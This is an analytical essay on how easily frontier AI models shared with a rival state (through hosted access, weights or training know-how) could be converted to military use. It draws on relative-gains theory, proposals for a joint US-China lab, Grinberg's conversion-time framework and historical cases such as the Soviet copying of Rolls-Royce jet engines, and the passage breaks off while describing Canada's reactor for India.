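# How readily shared frontier AI could be turned to military use

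## What sharing a frontier model would hand to a rival

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. One model can summarise a medical trial, write software, translate a phone call and plan a delivery route, without its developer having to choose among these tasks in advance. Civilian economies and armed forces both value this generality. A state considering sharing such a model with a rival therefore has to judge its convertibility, or how easily the rival could turn a civilian capability into military advantage, measured by the time, money and other resources required.

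Suppose the leading state offers its rival the use of its best model for medicine and basic science. The rival's hospitals would use it to sift patient records, and its chemists would use it to plan experiments. Its army would also want the model, to translate the intercepted messages its translators can't get to and to find flaws in other countries' software. The rival's government promises to use the model only for medicine and science. How much the leading state must rely on that promise depends on what it shared, which could be anything from a password to a team of engineers.

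American policy is currently against sharing frontier models with China. After Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, President Trump rejected joint work on AI, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the visit did produce a channel for handling AI incidents, but such a channel does not give either country the other's AI capabilities.

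Trump's remark is about relative gains, meaning what a state gets from a deal compared with what its rival gets. A state's absolute gain is what it gets regardless of what others get. If sharing a model is worth 6 to the leader (through trade, say, or fewer accidents) and 10 to the rival, the leader gains 6 in absolute terms, but its lead shrinks by 4. Political scientists such as Joseph Grieco and Robert Powell have disagreed about when a state should care about that relative loss. Much depends on whether the rival can turn its gain into weapons.

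### Three forms of sharing

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network on specialised chips and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. The weights fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. The most common alteration is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of material to adapt the model to a particular task. A hospital might fine-tune a model on radiology reports, and a navy might use sonar recordings. Someone without the weights can still reproduce some of a strong model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting enough of its answers and training another model on them.

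*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts what a state can share into the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money from AI's profits. Money is the least interesting here because the recipient can spend it on anything. For the other two, a wary supplier's most important choice is whether to keep the model on its own computers.

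| | Hosted access | Weights | Training know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient holds | An account, and the answers it has collected | A complete, copyable model | Methods, data recipes and practical experience |
| What else it needs | A connection, and staff to fit the model into their work | Chips and power to run it; engineers and its own data to adapt it | A large training cluster, data, skilled researchers and time |
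| Can the supplier withdraw it? | Yes, though not the answers already given | No | No; it can only stop teaching |
| Can the recipient build on it? | Somewhat, by distillation or whatever fine-tuning the supplier permits | Yes, by fine-tuning and by joining it to other software | Yes, including by training later models of its own |

With hosted access, the hospitals in the example send questions over the internet and receive answers. The supplier provides the chips and can record or filter the questions, offer last year's model instead of this year's, slow the service down, or close the account at any time. Companies already restrict access by country. Dennis and colleagues note that, as of January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all left China off the list of countries where they offered their main models, through either a website or a programming interface. But the supplier cannot take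 back an answer, and a customer who stores a great many answers over time has the data for distillation.

Sharing a model's weights is different, because the recipient can keep them permanently. Developers already release some models as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such models, points out that nobody can recall released weights and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. Both points would also apply to weights given privately to one government, though fewer people would have them. The army could run its copy on a closed network, where the supplier couldn't see how it was used, and fine-tune it on secret material that it would never have typed into a foreign company's website.

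A rival that received a model's weights would still need chips to run it. Each copy of a model can answer a limited number of questions an hour, so an intelligence service that wanted to read a whole country's traffic would need many copies. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the best AI chip China could buy under licence and that Washington had curtailed remote access to better ones, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A supplier could share weights and continue to restrict chips. That would limit the scale of the recipient's use more than the kinds of task it could do, and a job that needs only a few copies, such as searching one important program for flaws, would hardly be affected.

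Training know-how takes the longest of the three to become useful. A recipe for a frontier model won't help a hospital next month, and a state without the computing power to follow it may get nothing from it for years. But weights become outdated as better models appear, while people who have learned to build one model can build the next and choose its training data from the start. A supplier worried about the coming year might reasonably fear a transfer of weights more. Over a decade, I expect know-how to become the greater concern, at least if the rival has plenty of chips.

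### The case for a joint laboratory

The boldest argument for sharing with a rival is Goldstein and Salib's (2025) *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, which starts from the danger of the race itself. Coming second could be fatal if the winner gained complete military dominance, so a state that saw itself falling behind would have reason to attack before the race was over. Disarmament would remove the danger in principle, but they think it is too much to ask, because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up the medicines and economic growth it could bring. Giving up missiles involves no such loss and frees money for things like schools.

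Their way out relies on how easily software can be shared. Copying a model costs almost nothing, and one state's use of it leaves the other's copy intact, so a leader could let the laggard catch up instantly. If both states always had the best model, neither could win by having it. But they recognize that a state could secretly build a better model and share the worse one.

Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a top American lab with a top Chinese one (they suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek, under the name "OpenSeek"). The joint lab would hire the best researchers in both countries, and the two governments would put their AI funding into it, so that neither could easily do better alone. It would train one base model and fine-tune two versions to suit the two countries' politics and values. The governments would also split inference compute, the computing power for running models, roughly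 equally. Goldstein and Salib insist on this split because a state with 10,000 times less compute than the other could run 10,000 times fewer copies of the model, and sharing the weights would then matter very little.

Goldstein and Salib expect frontier models to have powerful military applications, so their proposal does not depend on keeping the shared model civilian. They want both sides to get these applications at the same time, to preserve the existing military balance. This is a coherent answer to the worry about relative gains, but it assumes that equal models and chips produce roughly equal force. If one army is much quicker at putting software to use, an equal split would still shift the balance in its favour.

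The secrecy problem does not entirely go away either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models competing companies rather than states, offers some support for open sharing, finding that it aligns each lab's incentives with coordination, provided every finding reaches every lab at once. It also points out that when all the labs follow a common rule, a secret advance still improves a cheat's odds of winning. A joint lab makes cheating harder, since the cheat has to outdo a very well-funded competitor, but the prize for succeeding would be as large as ever.

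### Sharing in exchange for restraint

*The IAEA Solution*, a working draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), makes a more cautious proposal that keeps the leader ahead. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. This pact resembles the arrangement behind the paper's namesake, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power under a treaty that commits most of them not to seek nuclear weapons.

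In the mathematical version, two states climb a ladder of AI knowledge, and the leader starts G rungs ahead. Each period, a state can choose to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research finds a new rung with probability ν and, with probability φ, causes an accident that lowers each state's payoff by λ. Transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race, is at an unknown height on the ladder. Once a state reaches it, that state gains τ every period and the other loses κ. Each ordinary rung is worth α per period, which goes entirely to a state that holds the rung alone and is split equally if both hold it.

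Under the pact, the laggard does no research, and whenever the leader finds a new rung, it shares one older rung with the laggard. Each discovery raises both states' income by α/2, and the gap stays at G. If the leader kept the older rung to itself, it would gain the full α and the laggard would gain nothing. The leader accepts half because it is now certain to reach transformative AI first (it never shares that final discovery) and because a second laboratory no longer causes accidents. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently.

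Stafford and Trager argue that paying a rival to stay out of the race often fails. If the leader makes regular payments, the laggard foresees that they will stop once the gap has grown too wide to close. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, and that threat makes the leader keep its word.

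Whether the two states make a deal therefore depends partly on the size of the gap. When everyday AI is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out or take a deal. When it is worth more and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high, a deal may need a gap that is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In their worked example, α is 0.9, τ is 1 and κ is 4. At a gap of two rungs, both states prefer a deal. At one rung the laggard would rather keep competing, and at three or more the leader would, because it expects to win. If α is too high compared with the cost of accidents, no gap leads to a deal.

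It is hard to say where the United States and China would fall on this ladder. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but the theory counts discoveries, and there is no way to convert months into discoveries. The value of everyday AI has certainly risen since 2022, which, according to the theory, makes a bargain harder to reach.

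For the present question, the larger gap in the theory is that it treats all rungs alike. The laggard's benefit from a shared discovery goes into the same α/2 whether the discovery is used to cure patients or guide missiles. Yet a leader might accept the pact if the older rungs were useful only in hospitals and refuse it if they were useful in a war next year. The pact enforces itself because the rival stays within reach, which is also what a defence ministry would like least about it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a related paper, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A one-off gift that closed the gap could remove that restraint.

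### Sharing benefits and sharing power

These proposals rest on a distinction between sharing benefits and sharing power. Sharing benefits gives the rival something it values, such as medicines the model helped to find, a portion of the profits, or perhaps closely monitored access for hospitals, while leaving the balance between the two states roughly unchanged. The narrowest version is help with safety alone. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, a technology for keeping control over nuclear weapons, as a case of a state making a competitor safer in its own interest. Sharing power, which changes the balance, would normally include giving the rival the weights of the best model, unmonitored use of that model, or a real say in how the leader develops the next one.

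The line between the two is blurry, and a large enough unconditional payment crosses it. If the leader wants its rival to give up a frontier programme, a few medicines may not be enough, particularly when the leader could stop sending them. Dennis and colleagues warn that a recipient that had planned on shared benefits could end up more vulnerable and dependent after a withdrawal than it was before. The ability to cut off hosted access makes sharing it tolerable to the supplier, but also gives the rival less reason to make a lasting concession in return.

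Whether an offer gives a rival a benefit or a share of power depends largely on how easily the technology can be converted to military use. Access to a medical assistant, for example, is a benefit if the army would need years of work to get anything from it, but a share of power if it would need only a weekend. Conversion time is the time between receiving a technology and gaining military capability from it. The head start is how much sooner the recipient fields a military use than it would have without the sharing. The two can differ widely. If China's own models trail by about seven months and keep pace, a single gift of weights should bring most military uses forward by at most seven months, however long each takes to build, because Chinese laboratories would soon have had an equivalent model to start from. Sharing know-how, or a new set of weights every year, could renew the head start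 indefinitely.

The leader in the example needs evidence on two questions before it answers its rival. The first is how quickly and fully an army could convert what the hospitals receive to military use, given everything else the army would have to supply itself. The second is whether any use restriction (a limit on what the recipient may or can do with the model) would hold once the army had a strong reason to break it, and whether the leader could tell if the army broke it.

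## When a rival's gain becomes a military threat

A leader deciding whether to share its model can estimate roughly what it would gain. It is harder to judge how much its rival's gain should matter, a question political scientists were debating long before frontier AI existed. In the 1980s, liberal institutionalists argued that states care mainly about their own gains, and that international institutions can help them cooperate even without a world government to enforce their promises. Realists thought this too optimistic. They argued that a state can ultimately rely only on itself, and that a trading partner may later invade it.

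Both camps used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), a commentary on the debate, gives a typical set of payoffs. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and the other player loses 10. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Over three rounds, each player loses 15 if both always defect but only 3 if both always cooperate, which is why institutionalists hoped repeated play would lead to cooperation. But according to the commentary, if one player can eliminate the other, there may be no next round, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

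### Putting a price on the gap

The players in that game count only their own losses. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that institutionalists had misread realism by assuming that states behave the same way, and so had underrated what anarchy (the absence of any authority above states) does to their willingness to cooperate. A state that fears its partner may turn down a profitable deal because the partner profits more. Grieco's argument fits into one line of algebra:

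U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds each unit of the gap between the two gains. U is what the deal is worth to the state after accounting for that gap.

Suppose sharing a model would bring the leader 10 and its rival 16, a gap of 6. The leader subtracts k times that gap from its own gain. With a k of 0.5, it subtracts 3 and values the deal at 7. With a k of 2, it subtracts 12, values the deal at −2 and refuses, although it would have been 10 better off in absolute terms. The leader refuses if k is above about 1.67.

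The formula doesn't supply a value for k, but several things should raise it. A state should worry more if its rival is an old enemy rather than an old ally, if it is declining rather than rising, and if the rival's gain is easy to convert to military use. A gap of 6 in cancer drugs and a gap of 6 in jet engines differ in the formula only through k, and most defence ministries would pick a much higher k for the engines.

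The formula's weakness is that it combines all the reasons for fearing a rival into one number, k. Two officials who disagree about sharing a model can each choose a k that gives the answer they wanted. To settle the disagreement, they would have to say what the rival could do with its advantage.

### What the rival could take by force

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game to show how the constraints states face could explain why some care about gaps in gains and others do not. Earlier writers had mostly explained this difference between realist and liberal states by giving them different preferences. Economists treat firms much as Powell treats states, as the 2025 commentary points out. They assume that a monopolist and a corner shop both want to maximise profit, and explain their different behaviour by the markets they are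 in.

On this approach, a state that cares only about its own total can still worry about a gap, because a rival may be able to use force to turn a relative advantage into an absolute gain, such as a province or a trade concession. Whether the rival would do so depends on how much damage it would suffer by fighting. A small advantage may be enough to tempt it if the damage would be slight, but if war would ruin even the winner, the leading state can safely let the rival gain more from a deal.

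Here is an example with invented numbers, far simpler than Powell's game. Suppose the gains are still 10 and 16, and the leader also holds something worth 200 to the rival, such as an island. Without the gap, the rival would have no chance of winning it in a war, and each unit of gap adds r to that chance. The rival would lose c by fighting, so with a gap of 6, war is worth 200 × r × 6 − c to it. Because the leader makes the final offer in any negotiation, it has to concede exactly that much to keep the peace, or nothing if the figure is negative.

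| r (added chance of victory per unit of gap) | c (rival's cost of fighting) | Leader's concession | Left of the leader's gain of 10 | k that gives the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 11 | −1 | 1.83 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the top row, the leader refuses to share because it expects to gain 10 now but hand over 11 later. Halving r, perhaps because the model is hard to use in weapons, makes sharing worthwhile. Even with r at 0.01, sharing is also worthwhile if the rival's cost of fighting exceeds 2.

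The last column, the concession divided by the gap, connects the two arguments. It corresponds to Grieco's k, but here k depends on the value of what the two states dispute, how readily an advantage becomes force (r), and what a state would lose by using force (c). According to the commentary, a 1994 article by Powell contains the same idea, treating a state's concern for relative gains as an outcome that theorists have to explain. For AI, the useful term is r, because it represents convertibility. A leader can try to lower r by choosing carefully what it shares, or raise c through deterrence.

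A rival's gains are more threatening when it can use them without much harm to itself, and that depends on the kind of force. A full-scale war between the United States and China could do either of them more harm than any island is worth, so a modest advantage in submarines would not be worth using. The same advantage in breaking into a ministry's computers could still be worth using, because such break-ins do the attacker little harm and seldom start a war.

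A rival may benefit from arms without threatening war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states whose arms also influence how they settle their other disputes. The states can agree to limit military competition, but only up to a "war constraint", because a state that disarms too far invites attack. Arming for deterrence also makes the status quo less attractive, which makes peace harder to protect and calls for still more arms. A leader that shared an AI model and then bought extra missiles to cover the risk would have to count this effect against the deal as well.

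Another political scientist, R. Harrison Wagner, thinks the contrast between absolute and relative gains is confused. If two states are dividing a dollar, every extra cent for one is a cent less for the other. The commentary, which supports Wagner's view, applies it to a 1993 border agreement that left China holding what it already held and India with less than it wanted. Any goodwill that followed came from a bargain in which China did better. Wagner's point holds for the island in the illustration, which only one state can have, but not for the 10 and the 16. Curing a patient in the rival's hospital takes nothing from the leader's patients. Any harm would come later, when the rival is stronger and the two states have to divide something.

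### More than two states

Duncan Snidal, also a political scientist, objected, and his central result was that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. If there are only two states, one that refuses a lopsided deal at least prevents the gap, but if there are twenty, the other eighteen go on dealing with its rival and with each other, and it falls behind most of them.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated this directly in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and Snidal replied with a further proof that his result did not depend on those assumptions. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other reasons why states are sensitive to gaps. By this stage, both Powell and Snidal said that their work drew on realism and on its liberal rival.

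In *Trading with the Enemy*, Liberman (1996) applied the objection to actual diplomacy. He argued that when there are several great powers and alliances shift easily, cutting trade with one of them is unlikely to make a state much safer. The countries that most threaten each other probably have little to gain from trade anyway, and a trade quarrel can make a possible enemy a more likely one. Liberman also thought that earlier studies had exaggerated the evidence because they failed to separate policies meant to protect security from those meant to protect prosperity. He studied Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, and found that relative gains mattered little in both cases.

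Both pairs of countries later fought each other, so the cases are better evidence of how governments behaved than of whether they were right. But cutting off trade could also go badly. In 1941 the United States embargoed oil exports to Japan, which bought more than 80 percent of its oil from America and had nowhere else to get it. Grinberg (2025) argues in *Trade in War*, a book about why countries keep trading with their enemies during war, that the pressure was great enough to lead to the attack on Pearl Harbor.

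How far these objections apply to frontier AI depends on who else could supply it. Grinberg argues that the United States could not have stopped China's rise by refusing to trade after the Cold War, because Japan and Europe would have sold China much the same things and grown richer at America's expense. Unlike most goods, the best AI models have very few sellers, and China's main alternative to an American model is a Chinese one some months later. That is much closer to Grieco's two-state world than to Snidal's world of many states.

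### The speed of a product

States at war still trade with each other, even though concern about relative gains should be most likely to stop trade when the buyer is already using force. Grinberg explains this with two factors that vary by product: how long the buyer would take to convert it into military capability, and how much revenue the seller would lose by ending the trade.

A ban on sales makes sense only when the enemy could convert the product to military use before the war ends and the stakes justify the lost revenue. If conversion would take longer than the seller expects the war to last, the trade can go on. A seller will sacrifice valuable industries in a fight for survival, but not in a small, distant war.

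Grinberg divides conversion time into four parts: arranging the purchase, transporting the goods, manufacturing what the army needs and, if the benefit comes as money, collecting the tax. Gunpowder requires almost none of these steps. When the Dutch besieged the town of Grave during the wars of Louis XIV, the French commander, acting on orders, sold them some. Raw gemstones are at the other extreme, because jewellers must set them, foreign customers must pay for them and officials must collect tax before there is money for rifles. A product's connection with weapons is a poor guide to how quickly it converts. Wheat can become bread for soldiers in less than a day, while a metal bolt takes about 22 months to become part of a finished F-35 fighter.

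Stockpiles further delay the point at which a rival's gain becomes a military threat. An army with a month's gunpowder in store gets no more firepower from another month's supply until the store is empty, although it can resell the surplus and spend the money on something else.

Governments rank products using whatever their embassies and industries can tell them, rather than calculating any of this to the day, and they sometimes get it badly wrong. During the Crimean War, British officials thought it fairly safe to keep trading with Russia because they assumed that Russian aristocrats kept nearly all the profits and the Russian government got almost nothing.

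Grinberg also departs from the usual way of counting relative gains, which measures both sides' gains in dollars, much as V and W share a unit in Grieco's formula. A state at war instead measures its own gains by long-run revenue and its enemy's by how quickly the enemy can make military use of them. Selling truck engines at the same market price may be an equal exchange in peacetime but a loss for the seller in wartime. A billion dollars that reaches the enemy after the war matters little to the seller.

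### Saddles, then leather, then machines

Grinberg's most detailed evidence comes from Britain's conduct in the First World War. In 1911 the government set up a committee to plan its trade policy for a war with Germany. The General Staff warned against counting on less than six months of fighting, and the committee assumed that the war would not be very long. Its members all agreed that nobody should sell Germany arms and that goods for purely civilian manufacturing were harmless. They argued mostly about raw materials. The committee recommended banning those most important to German industry, including cotton, rubber and coal, but the cabinet rejected this. Grinberg thinks the cabinet was consistent, since a short war would end before the shortage affected German factories.

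Britain's export ban lists of August 1914 were short. One named 34 kinds of product that could not leave Britain, and another named 59 that could not go to countries next to the enemy. Machine guns were on neither list, because officers believed they were useful only in wars of attrition, and Britain wasn't expecting one. In November, as trench warfare set in, Britain banned the export of pickaxes and shovels to the enemy. It added machine guns to the ban the following February.

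From then on, Britain extended its export bans from finished military goods to the materials and machines used to make them. It had banned military saddles and harnesses at the outbreak of war, but added saddle leather in October 1914 and harness-making machines only in December 1917. It banned uniforms from the start, suitable woollen cloth from October 1914, and second-hand uniforms, which someone would have to take apart for the material, from May 1916. On average, Britain took about nine months to ban a finished product, a year for an intermediate one, a year and a half for a raw material, and two years for a substitute from which the enemy might recover something useful.

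The pace of new bans followed British expectations too. In the three periods when leaders thought the war would be long, they added an average of about 21, 30 and 17 products a month. In the two later spells of optimism they added about 6 and 12. (The opening months of the war, when they expected a quick victory, averaged 27, but that includes the original lists.)

This is good evidence that British officials took time into account, though Grinberg had no direct measure of how long Germany would need to convert each product and used the product's stage of manufacture instead. Officials would have produced a similar order if they had simply banned the most warlike products first and worked down the list. The committee's papers help to rule this out, since its members repeatedly discussed how long economic pressure and the rerouting of trade would take. Sir Robert Chalmers of the Treasury,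 for instance, said that economic pressure would not be worth using if Germany quickly defeated France.

Britain's ban on direct trade with Germany from the start of the war is an important exception. Britain imposed it mainly because the committee feared public outrage, while allowing most indirect trade through neutral countries to continue. The Board of Trade also licensed merchants to buy German dyes and potash that British industry could not get elsewhere. Britain didn't stop the last of its trade with the enemy until October 1918, about six weeks before the war ended.

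The machine gun example should worry a government sharing AI, because British officials applied a sensible rule to a war of movement that lasted about three months. A government that listed harmless uses for a model would be making a similar guess about the next war.

### German dyes

Germany relaxed its rules on dye exports during the First World War. Before 1914, German factories dominated the world market, and British, French and Russian textile mills depended on them. Some of the same chemicals could be used in explosives, and other dyes coloured army cloth and ships. Grinberg recounts that Germany banned dye exports in August 1914, relaxed the ban at the end of the month, and reimposed it in September.

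That November, Sweden asked to buy the intermediate materials used in making dyes. It promised not to resell them to England, or to sell England anything made from them, and offered bonds as security. Germany expected Sweden to keep these promises but still refused, because German materials would cover Swedish demand and free Sweden's own materials for the English market. A promise to use shared AI only for civilian purposes has the same weakness. Even if a rival's hospitals use the shared model exactly as agreed, doing so may free the engineers and computers that ran the domestic model for military work.

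By the end of 1916 Germany was desperate for foreign currency, and Russian buyers were offering extraordinary prices. The head of Germany's central office for the chemical industry proposed selling dyes to Russia directly. Around the same time, the High Command became convinced that unrestricted submarine warfare would win the war within six months. The Naval Office still objected that antifouling paint would go straight onto enemy ships, while the finance minister wanted the sales made as fast as possible. The two countries finished negotiating by the end of February 1917, and Germany began exporting dyes to Russia while they were still at war.

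Grinberg attributes this to conversion time, because Russia would not have long enough to benefit. The timing supports her, but a government that short of money might have sold the dyes anyway, and we can't separate the two motives in this case. The forecast was also wrong, since the war went on for another 21 months, although Russia was effectively out of it by the end of 1917. A rule that compares conversion time with the length of a war depends on forecasting that length accurately, and generals who are about to launch an offensive tend to expect a short war.

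### How much sooner the rival would be ready

Grinberg does not discuss AI models, but she thinks services can have conversion times too, and gives building custom software as a slow example. For a model's weights, most of the steps on her list take almost no time. Transport means copying a file, and there is no tax to collect if the army uses the model itself. The production stage still takes time, because the army has to connect the model to its own data and equipment, test the result and train people to use it.

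The bigger difficulty is that a wartime theory depends on the war ending, and Grinberg stresses that peace has no such cutoff. An embargo on a rival's military technology has to continue indefinitely, because the rival can catch up once it stops. She sees the American restrictions on advanced chips for China as a current example. The restrictions separate products by danger, blocking chips smaller than 14 nanometres and leaving the industry's other trade alone. But the United States has no equivalent of CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western suppliers coordinated their controls, and Grinberg expects the policy to make China's access more expensive without preventing it.

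For a single gift of AI, however, the date when the rival's own laboratories would catch up can replace the end of the war, since the gift matters only until then. Suppose the laboratories would need L months to catch up, and the army needs c months to prepare for a particular use. The head start is how much earlier the army finishes preparing with the gift than without it.

If the army can prepare on older models, it can begin today whether or not the leader shares anything. With the shared model, it is ready in month c. Without it, the army needs both to finish preparing and to wait for its country's own new model, so it is ready in month L or month c, whichever is later. Sharing therefore gives it a head start of max(0, L − c) months. If preparation has to wait for the new model, the army is ready in month c with sharing and month L + c without it, so the head start is always L months.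 The table assumes L is 5 months, only as an illustration.

| When can the army prepare? | Preparation needed | Ready with sharing | Ready without sharing | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, on older models | 2 months | Month 2 | Month 5 | 3 months |
| Now, on older models | 24 months | Month 24 | Month 24 | None |
| Only with the new model | 2 months | Month 2 | Month 7 | 5 months |
| Only with the new model | 24 months | Month 24 | Month 29 | 5 months |

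The two 24-month rows show that a long conversion time is not reassuring by itself. An army that needs two years to fit a model into its aircraft gains nothing from the shared model if it can do all that work on older ones, because a domestic equivalent will arrive long before it finishes. But if the work can't start until the army has the new model, it gains the full five months. The leader therefore also needs to know how much of the work the army can do in advance.

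Most real projects would combine work that depends on the new model with work that doesn't. An army can build secure networks and label its sonar recordings with any model, or none, but it probably has to repeat some tests whenever the model changes. Suppose a 24-month project includes 3 months of work that can be done with an older model and 21 that must wait for the new one. With sharing, the project finishes in month 24. Without sharing, it finishes in month 26, because the last 21 months of work can't start until month 5. The head start is two months, which is L (five months here) minus the three months of work the army could do in advance.

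A well-prepared army therefore gains more from a shared model than an unprepared one. If it has already built a system around an older model and designed it so that models are easy to swap, it has done the advance work and gains the full five months. So sharing the same model with the same rival might be more dangerous for the leader in three years than today, even if the lag between their laboratories has not changed.

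L will also vary with the task. If an army's own model already translates intercepted messages well enough, a better translator adds little, just as more weapons add little to a full stockpile in Grinberg's sense, so L is close to zero for that task. For finding software flaws, L may be several months, a lag that controlled tests can measure. The seven-month American lead mentioned earlier is an average over many such tasks. Replacing the 5 in the table with 7 gives head starts of 5, 0, 7 and 7 months.

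The military value of a few months' lead depends on what the rival can do in that time. If crises came at random, about once in ten years, the chance of one starting in any particular three-month period would be only 2 or 3 percent, but the rival may start one itself. It could hardly plan an invasion around such a short advantage. A spy agency, however, could steal many secrets in three months and still have them after the other side caught up. It might also keep hidden access to a power company's network.

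The expected length of a war also matters. Grinberg thinks that a war between the United States and China would probably be short and limited, because both countries would fear nuclear escalation. This makes her hopeful about trade, since much of it is in goods that could not be converted to military use in time to affect such a war. AI gives less reason for hope, because a short war favours whatever is ready on the first day, and that would include any AI system the rival had finished preparing in peacetime.

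### What the formulas leave out

A head start puts the rival ahead of where it would have been, but the rival may still be behind the leader, whose own army may have had the model for months. A rival that gains three months could still be a year behind, in which case the leader has lost some of its advantage but remains the stronger side. To convert those months into Powell's r, the leader would have to know how much they change the rival's chance of winning, and armies rarely know how much even their own equipment changes their chances.

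The calculation also treats a military use as either ready or not. It leaves out scale, which depends largely on the rival's chips and could matter more than the head start. It also doesn't distinguish between uses that would win a battle and uses that would reduce paperwork.

Sharing may also change L. The rival's researchers could study the weights or use distillation, and catch up faster next time. Or the rival's government might cut its spending on a technology it was getting free, roughly as Stafford and Trager's pact would require, and fall further behind. Either effect could outlast the original head start by years.

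Grinberg also points out that states differ in how well they turn economic gains into military strength and in how much they want to. America's European allies, for example, have gained a great deal from trade but, to Washington's frustration, have preferred to spend the proceeds on other things. So two rivals with the same model, chips and L could have very different values of c, and the leader would have to estimate those values from outside, with limited means of telling military projects from civilian ones.

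## Past technology transfers made for peaceful use

Governments have misjudged how long a rival would need to convert goods to military use before, even with goods much easier to understand than a frontier model. British jet engines ended up in Soviet fighters, a Canadian research reactor supplied the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, and Japanese machine tools went to a Soviet shipyard under false papers. Only the Indian case really fits the description of a broken promise, though all three are often described that way.

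### Jet engines for the Soviet Union

In the spring of 1946 the Soviet Union asked to buy Rolls-Royce's Nene and Derwent jet engines and the rights to manufacture them. Britain had large war debts and wanted Soviet timber. Ministers refused the manufacturing rights. They also held back the engines for several months on security grounds, but allowed their sale that autumn. Rolls-Royce sent 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents between December 1946 and January 1948. Britain also let two Soviet inspectors check the final assembly, testing and packing, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 10 November 1948).

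The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had warned that the Soviets might be making copies in as little as three to five years. They needed about 18 months from the first shipment, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, and put the copies into a new fighter, the MiG-15. A. R. W. Low, a junior supply minister, told the Commons in June 1953 that the Soviets had a prototype by July 1948 and fighter squadrons by October 1949. The whole conversion therefore took just under three years.

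It went quickly partly because, as Low told the Commons, the Soviets already had an airframe ready for a high-speed engine. Soviet engineers soon had metric drawings of the Derwent, but they struggled to match its heat-resistant alloy, and combustion chambers cracked in their early copies. Britain had refused them the manufacturing rights, so they solved these problems themselves.

We Are The Mighty, a popular military website, reports that the Soviets agreed to use the engines only for non-military purposes. This is doubtful, because nobody mentioned such a pledge when the Commons argued about the sale in November 1948, November 1951 and June 1953, although it would have given the ministers responsible a useful excuse. They said instead that the Nene was on the "Open" list and that refusing a licence would have gone against the general export policy of the time. So although the sale is good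 evidence of how long conversion to military use takes, it is poor evidence of whether buyers keep promises of peaceful use.

Low estimated that Britain led the Soviets in jet engines by about five years in 1946, and that the sale cut this lead by about two years. If so, the MiG-15 might have reached Soviet squadrons in late 1951 without the sale, more than a year into the Korean War. Instead it was available for most of the war. It was 100 miles an hour faster in level flight than the American F-80C, and only the F-86 could match it.

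Labour politicians disputed how much the Soviets had gained. George Wigg, the MP who had called the 1953 debate, said the Nene was obsolete and the real secret was how to make it. In November 1951, another MP told the Commons that Ministry of Supply experts thought the Soviets could not have learned anything new from the engines. That is hard to believe, because the air minister reported in the same exchange that captured MiG-15 engines were copies of the Nene, some improved to give more thrust.

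The critics had a better argument about what the Soviets might have built without the Nene. A secret British intelligence paper, reproduced by History Commons, describes a Soviet axial-flow engine of 1946–47, the type that later replaced the Nene's design. The paper suggests that the Soviets dropped the project, which was having many setbacks, when the Nene became available. But Low told the House of Commons he had found no reason to think the Nene had diverted Soviet effort from axial engines. In any case, the Soviets had powerful axial engines of their own by May 1954, when they flew new bombers over Red Square. The two-year figure is an official's estimate of something nobody could observe, and Low was attacking the previous government when he gave it.

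Rolls-Royce had been confident of staying well ahead of any customer, and Britain did go on to develop better engines. But this did little to help the American pilots in Korea, because the engine Rolls-Royce was about to replace was still better than anything the Soviets had of their own. A state that shares last year's AI model because it has a newer one would be relying on the same reasoning.

Britain was more careful with its next engine, the Avon, which powered later versions of the Comet airliner. The cabinet decided that for the first 18 months British technicians would do all scheduled maintenance, on British territory, and that any spare engines abroad would stay in buildings the British owned and supervised. Officials also considered chaining the spares to the floor. The United States still objected because it did not trust airlines to put security before profit. Three fatal explosions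 grounded the Comet before these controls could be tested.

### A reactor for India

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later known as CIRUS, under an aid scheme called the Colombo Plan. Canada required India to promise in writing that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. According to NonPro Archive's summary of the agreement, India provided the site, local labour and materials, while Canada paid the external costs of design and manufacture and trained the staff. The United States supplied half of the first load of uranium and the heavy water that moderates the reaction.

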